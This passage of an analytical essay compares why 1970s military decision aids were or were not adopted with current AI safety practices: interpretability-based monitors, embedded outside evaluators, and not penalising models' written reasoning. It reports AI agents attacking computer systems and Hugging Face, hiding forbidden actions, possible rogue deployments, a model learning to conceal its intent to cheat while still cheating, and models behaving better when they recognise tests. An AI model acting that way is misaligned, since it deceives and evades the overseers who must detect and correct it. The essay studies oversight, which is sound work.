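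In Navy exercises, submarine commanders waited far too long to fire their torpedoes, and the Office of Naval Research paid Brown's firm to develop an aid that would help them choose the moment. The first analyses confirmed the delay. When Brown talked to commanders, he learned that they got credit for locating the enemy precisely but no penalty for taking risks that might have killed them in a war. Waiting was sensible for an officer who wanted promotion, so a better calculation would not have solved the Navy's problem. Brown asked to study the reward system instead, but the grant was for decision aids, so his firm gave up the grant and found other money for the study.

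*Decision Aiding Research Needs* (Brown, 2008) lists four conditions that an aid must meet. It must use everything the decision maker normally knows, ask for inputs that people can supply accurately, produce results they can use, and suit the institution. An aid can fail if it misses any one of these, even if it does well on the other three. For example, if an aid offers 90 percent of the possible improvement but people follow its advice one time in ten, it delivers about 9 percent of that improvement.

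Brown thought researchers had little reason to worry about this because universities and journals reward complete answers to narrow questions. He felt the same temptation while planning work on a Bayesian tool for reconciling different estimates of the same quantity. He could improve the tool's logic, which was already fairly good, or the way it obtained judgments from people, which was poor. He was more comfortable working on the logic and thought that work more likely to win funding and publication. But he treated the two weaknesses as the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with the tool's total weakness as the longest side. If the logic's weakness is 1 and that of the judgments is 3, the total is √10, or about 3.16. Halving the weakness in the judgments reduces the total to 1.80, while halving the weakness in the logic reduces it only to 3.04. The triangle is a rough guess, but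 it shows how effort can go into the less important weakness.

Practitioners see the important faults but seldom have the money to study them. Brown wrote in an earlier article that clients pay only for the best methods already available, and that until recently research agencies had funded only conventional academic work.

Researchers in the field reached a similar assessment. In the 1980s a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, reported that people used decision tools on only a tiny fraction of the decisions that could benefit from them. In 1987 a Defense Department roundtable, whose report Tolcott and Holt edited, brought Simon, Amos Tversky and other researchers together with practitioners. As Brown tells it, they agreed that recent research had made important scientific advances but had hardly influenced practice, and that little current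 research addressed the problems holding practice back. The main exception was the influence diagram, a drawing of how choices and uncertain events affect one another. Brown's company convened the meeting and had an interest in more funding for practical research, but several participants were judging their own field and had no obvious reason to make it look irrelevant.

Brown's argument fits the early work on PIP, where psychologists spent years on the causes of conservatism while the problem of overlapping reports remained unsolved. It explains less well why some aids lasted and others did not, because Decisions and Designs built both the readiness model and R-SCREEN in the same decade and with many of the same professional habits. Brown's remedy, giving users control over the analysts, fits this difference better than his diagnosis does. The Marine Corps apparently drafted the structure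 of the readiness model itself, which gave it that control.

### A comparison with medicine

Doctors also make urgent judgments from unreliable signs, but they see many similar patients and often learn the right diagnosis afterwards. They can therefore test decision aids in ways that military staffs cannot. In 1972 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds published a trial of a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain using Bayes' theorem and probabilities drawn from earlier patients' records. The program was right in 92 percent of 304 new cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 80 percent.

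In a later trial at eight centres with more than 16,000 patients, the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 46 to 65 percent after the centres introduced the system. Some of that gain may have come from the standard forms and regular feedback that accompanied the computer. Even so, the evidence was far better than for any military aid, yet the program did not become a normal part of emergency care, so proof of benefit is evidently not enough to secure adoption in medicine either.

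In 2005, Kensaku Kawamoto and colleagues reviewed 70 trials of clinical decision support systems and found that about two thirds of the systems improved what doctors did. Systems that gave advice automatically, as part of the doctor's normal work, succeeded in 75 percent of the trials, while those that doctors had to seek out never succeeded. The trials covered very different systems, and better practice during a trial does not show that doctors kept using the system afterward. But the size of the difference supports the view that an aid does best when using it takes no separate effort, and both OPINT and the CIA's Bayesian rounds required a great deal of separate effort.

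### How much eleven cases can show

Fit with existing work, labour saved, and protection for the people who decide best distinguish the aids that lasted from the rest. Lack of proof and dependence on an early sponsor were common to both groups, as were the developers' incentives, at least within Decisions and Designs. The three stronger explanations are hard to tell apart because decisions about equipment, readiness and budgets have nearly all the favourable features at once: they allow time, they recur, and somebody has to justify the result. Evidence from medicine independently supports fit and labour saved, while support for protection comes mainly from the military and intelligence cases.

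With only eleven cases, a false explanation can easily look right. If an irrelevant feature happens to be present in five of them, the chance that all three lasting cases have it is 10 in 165, or about 6 percent. Anyone who checks seven unrelated features of this kind has about a 35 percent chance of finding at least one that all three share. The actual problem is worse, because the three lasting cases also shared a method, a main contractor and a decade.

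Most of the detailed accounts come from people who built the aids or ran the trials, and Tolcott later worked for Brown's company. Secrecy also distorts the record. Tolcott gave references only where a description was publicly available, so a warning aid used inside a classified system might leave no trace in the open literature, whether it worked well or failed.

Not every aid deserved to be adopted. The structured techniques and the forecasting contests show that quality does not fully explain which aids were adopted. But poor inputs were a serious reason to doubt the aids that combined evidence about an enemy, and analysts who said they could not judge likelihood ratios were often describing a real defect.

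*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives a more general reason for caution. It shows that the value of a fallible aid depends heavily on whether its user can tell when the aid, or his own judgment, is likely to be wrong. If he can't, considering the advice and sometimes accepting it does harm.

An aid that is less accurate than an officer can make his decisions worse if he cannot tell when it is right. In an invented example, an officer choosing between two options is right 70 percent of the time, an aid is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 46 cases out of 100, and the officer is right in 28 of those. If he follows the aid in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, his accuracy falls to 65 percent. If he could always tell which of them was right, it would rise to 88 percent.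 With an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, following it in a random half of the disagreements would raise his accuracy to 75 percent, but following it every time would raise it to 80 percent.

The officers and analysts of the 1970s did not know which of these situations they were in, because nobody had measured how often their aids were right. Ignoring such an aid was defensible, though the laboratory test of OPINT suggests it was sometimes a mistake.

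## What the record suggests for putting AI safety research into practice

AI companies must now decide, much as officers and analysts did in the 1970s, whether to make time for tools and rules whose benefit is hard to prove. By late 2026 the companies had begun to use tools that read a model's internal activity and to admit outside evaluators to their offices, and many safety researchers were advising them not to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. The military aids that lasted fitted existing work, saved labour and protected the people who made the decisions. The three AI practices share these advantages to very different degrees.

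### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, long aimed to explain fully how such a model works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were making better progress. Anthropic now uses some of these tools in monitors it runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

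Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work directly on safety problems and measure their progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended tasks that researchers can test on today's models. One influence on him was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Both teams had concluded that their earlier research was too far from practice, which is close to Brown's complaint about decision analysts. Their verdict is credible because they were criticising their own programmes, but it does not show that the new work will succeed.

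Some of the demand now comes from people with practical work to complete. Anthropic's staff have had to investigate cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Ordinary monitoring relies on a model's answers and written reasoning, which are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

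The cost falls largely on whoever has to read the alarms. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 90:

new odds = (1 / 9,999) × 90 ≈ 1 to 111

In a million actions, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. If staff added a second, equally accurate monitor that reads different evidence, and looked only at actions that both flagged, they would find 81 harmful actions among about 181 alarms. But these figures hold only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently. If both wrongly flag the same harmless actions, the second alarm adds nothing, like the second report from one intercepted message in the warning example. So a tool that reads activations is most valuable if it catches what the written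 reasoning leaves out, and its developers should measure directly whether it does.

Interpretability also has powerful patrons. When OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was especially interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Colby's interest similarly helped the CIA's methodologists get a hearing, and their work declined after he left. A production monitor is probably more likely than a research project to survive the loss of a patron, because someone would have to decide to switch it off. But it is unclear whether Anthropic's engineers could keep the tools running without the researchers who built them, which is the test of routine use.

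### Evaluators inside the companies

Beginning with GPT-4, OpenAI let independent teams test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outside tester cannot see. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the version a tester would normally receive. Apollo makes its money from evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound.

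METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, had tried a deeper form of access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company supplied its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down.

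The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgment. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to the assessment. Decisions and Designs depended on its clients in much the same way but seldom described the effect so frankly.

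The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure for access. In September Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work at the company, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Goodfire and the nonprofit research group Transluce as the company's first assessors.

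The terms of embedded evaluations differ a good deal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo Research's terms, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangements at OpenAI.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
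| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what its employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |
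| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Critics thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to meet employees it had not already approved. Transluce agreed with the critics on the main point, writing that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

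It is hard for evaluators to be independent when the company they examine controls their working conditions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in that company. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff, supplies their equipment and pays for the computing. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. That may be the most useful arrangement for the researchers, since they can act on the findings directly, but it is a poor substitute for an inspection.

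METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how much the terms matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for a large part of the argument, whereas a sceptic with the Army's radio model could change the weights and recalculate the result.

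Still, the evaluators have publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. There are also signs that the reviews have a practical effect. After an earlier one, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public risk report for February along the lines METR had anticipated.

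Such revisions are easier to count than accidents that didn't happen. An evaluation programme could record how many serious problems outsiders found that the company had missed, and how many of those the company then fixed. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Those reports will measure access, but not whether it made anyone safer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

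The companies have a reason to want outside evaluators, because a favourable outside report is more credible than their own assurances. An unfavourable one exposes them to criticism, as DIA's percentages exposed its analysts. Redaction rights, narrow scopes and short pilots limit that exposure, though the companies also have real secrets to protect. If the explanation from the military cases is right, a company will be most tempted to reduce access when the evaluators are finding the most problems. This is an inference, and the programmes are too new to test it.

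### Leaving written reasoning alone

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AI companies monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Many safety researchers therefore advise companies not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and still cheated often. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 180 of them in its reasoning. After the penalty, it takes 190 shortcuts and mentions 60. A monitor that reads only the reasoning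 would detect two thirds fewer shortcuts, although the model takes only 5 percent fewer. The number of undetected shortcuts rises from 20 to 130.

The OpenAI experiment covered only programming tasks, but its result fits the reason for the rule. Researchers can see the damage only if they can detect cheating without relying on the model's reasoning. A team that counted only the confessions in that reasoning would record a success, much as Edwards's test of PIP rewarded extreme odds whether or not the evidence justified them.

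The rule against penalizing a model's reasoning during training takes hardly any work to follow. It mainly benefits the staff who monitor models, while the people who train them give up an easy way to remove alarming text. DIA's percentages also took only moments to add, but the practice ended once its sponsors had left. A rule against doing something is even easier to lose because it produces no report whose absence people would notice, and a mistake in setting up a training run could break it without anyone deciding to. An automatic check that stops a training run when a penalty reaches the reasoning would depend less on people's memory. The case for this check, and for putting a named person in charge of it, is an inference.

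Even if the company follows the rule perfectly, the benefit will not last indefinitely. If models can do more of their work without writing it down, monitors will learn less from the written reasoning. The rule gives other methods, including the interpretability tools, time to become reliable.

### Where the military comparison fails

European Command's staff officers had to manage alone between the developers' visits. Safety researchers at an AI company may sit beside the engineers who train the models and can put a tool straight into the software those engineers use. This removes much of the distance between developers and users that led people to stop using the earlier aids. It also makes adoption harder to judge, because the developers never leave, and a monitor they must constantly repair is still in trial even if it runs every day.

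Researchers can also test a model far more often than anyone could test a headquarters. A proper test of a decision aid would have taken European Command nearly eight years, whereas an AI company could run as many trials overnight. But tests that resemble one another contain less information than their number suggests. If *n* runs come from scenarios repeated *m* times each, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of *r*, then:

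effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 350 runs consist of seven scenarios repeated 50 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the runs provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. Writing new scenarios would help much more than repeating the old ones. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which was not a problem with the radios or the battalions' checklists. Researchers can therefore get better evidence than the military had, but a large number of runs does not guarantee it.

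Regulation could create lasting demand for AI safety research, as required inspections did for the Marine Corps readiness model. A legal duty to admit evaluators would still apply after a company changed its chief executive. In the United States, such a duty was still only in draft in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. He doubts that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. An order can also produce compliance without much use, as it did with the structured techniques.

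The largest difference may be how quickly the methods age. The Marine Corps used its readiness system for more than 25 years. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The original gave equal weight to many positions in a text, including some that mostly added noise. The new version groups the activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

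A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Goodfire researchers, reported that most neurons, the small units inside a network, respond rarely and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Much of the field had treated individual neurons as too tangled to interpret and had built elaborate methods to get around them. If the paper is right, some tools will become obsolete without having failed. A company's decision to drop one tool is therefore weak evidence that it has lost interest in the problem, and keeping the same tool for ten years might be a sign that it has fallen behind the research.

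### Marchio's advice on AI in intelligence work

Marchio draws lessons from the 1970s for intelligence agencies that are now adopting AI. He thinks agencies should show that a tool is worth having, make sure that the data it needs exist, and make sure that people can understand its results. Even Colby, who supported the new methods of his day, wrote in the margin of a 1974 memorandum about them, "I confess I need a glossary." Marchio also thinks that the analysts who deal with a question should work in one team with the tool's designers, and that agencies need written guidance on when, why and how to use the tool.

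Marchio stresses training, recruitment and support from senior leaders. He also shows that that support is fragile, since four directors of central intelligence tried to drive reform between 1972 and 1976, each with his own priorities. He concludes that agencies must work at improving analysis continuously instead of in bursts. Enthusiasm may not be enough, because the new methods took more of each analyst's time and required more meetings and coordination, according to a 1976 CIA study.

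The agencies have followed part of this advice. Directive 505 created a Chief AI Officer to set the direction for AI across all of them. But Marchio points out that the directive contains little guidance on using AI in analysis, and that most of the work of fitting AI into analysts' practice lies ahead. His lessons concern agencies that use AI. Applying them to companies that build it is an inference, but a reasonable one, since adoption in both settings depends on busy specialists changing how they work.

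### Lessons for safety research

The best-supported lesson is to design tools with the people who will use them. Marchio recommends this, and the Marine Corps readiness model is consistent with it. How to do it in an AI company has to be inferred. For a monitor, the important users are the people who answer the alarms. Researchers should find out how many alarms these people can examine each day before choosing a threshold. If they can examine 200, they will learn to ignore a monitor that raises 10,000. These users should also help decide which failures matter most.

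Researchers should start scoring results while the work still has a sponsor, which DIA failed to do consistently with its percentages. Anthropic did better in at least one case. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September on its biological weapons safeguards, and that it completed the goal on 6 October. The company judged its own success, which is a weakness, but it had named the comparison and the deadline before it knew the result.

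The choice of score matters as much as the date. The OpenAI experiment suggests that every measure of good behaviour should have a second measure that the training cannot affect in the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would give later evaluators a baseline. But the figures describe conditions inside the company and would not by themselves show that any safety method works.

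Each practice also needs an owner and a budget that do not depend on one executive's enthusiasm. This is an inference from the contrast between the readiness model, which became part of a required inspection, and the Bayesian reports, which remained extra work. The owner of the reasoning rule needs the authority to stop a training run. The budget for monitors has to cover the people who read the alarms as well as the researchers who build the tool. If the product team pays for the alarm readers' time while the safety team gets the credit, the product team will have good reason to let the work lapse.

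Outside evaluations need protection in case their findings are unwelcome. The military record suggests that people resist numbers that expose them, so it would help to settle the rules on redaction, access and withdrawal before anyone knows the findings. Two current terms are worth copying: Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and METR and Apollo can explain publicly how missing evidence limits their conclusions. It is unknown whether such terms would still be followed after a damaging report.

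Finally, because the tools change so quickly, a company should commit to the task rather than to a particular tool. It could require a check, using the best method available at the time, for misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. It could also keep a private collection of past incidents for comparing each new tool with the old one, and add to it regularly because models may learn to recognise familiar cases. This too is an inference, and it departs from the military precedent, where the readiness model lasted partly because nobody had to replace it.
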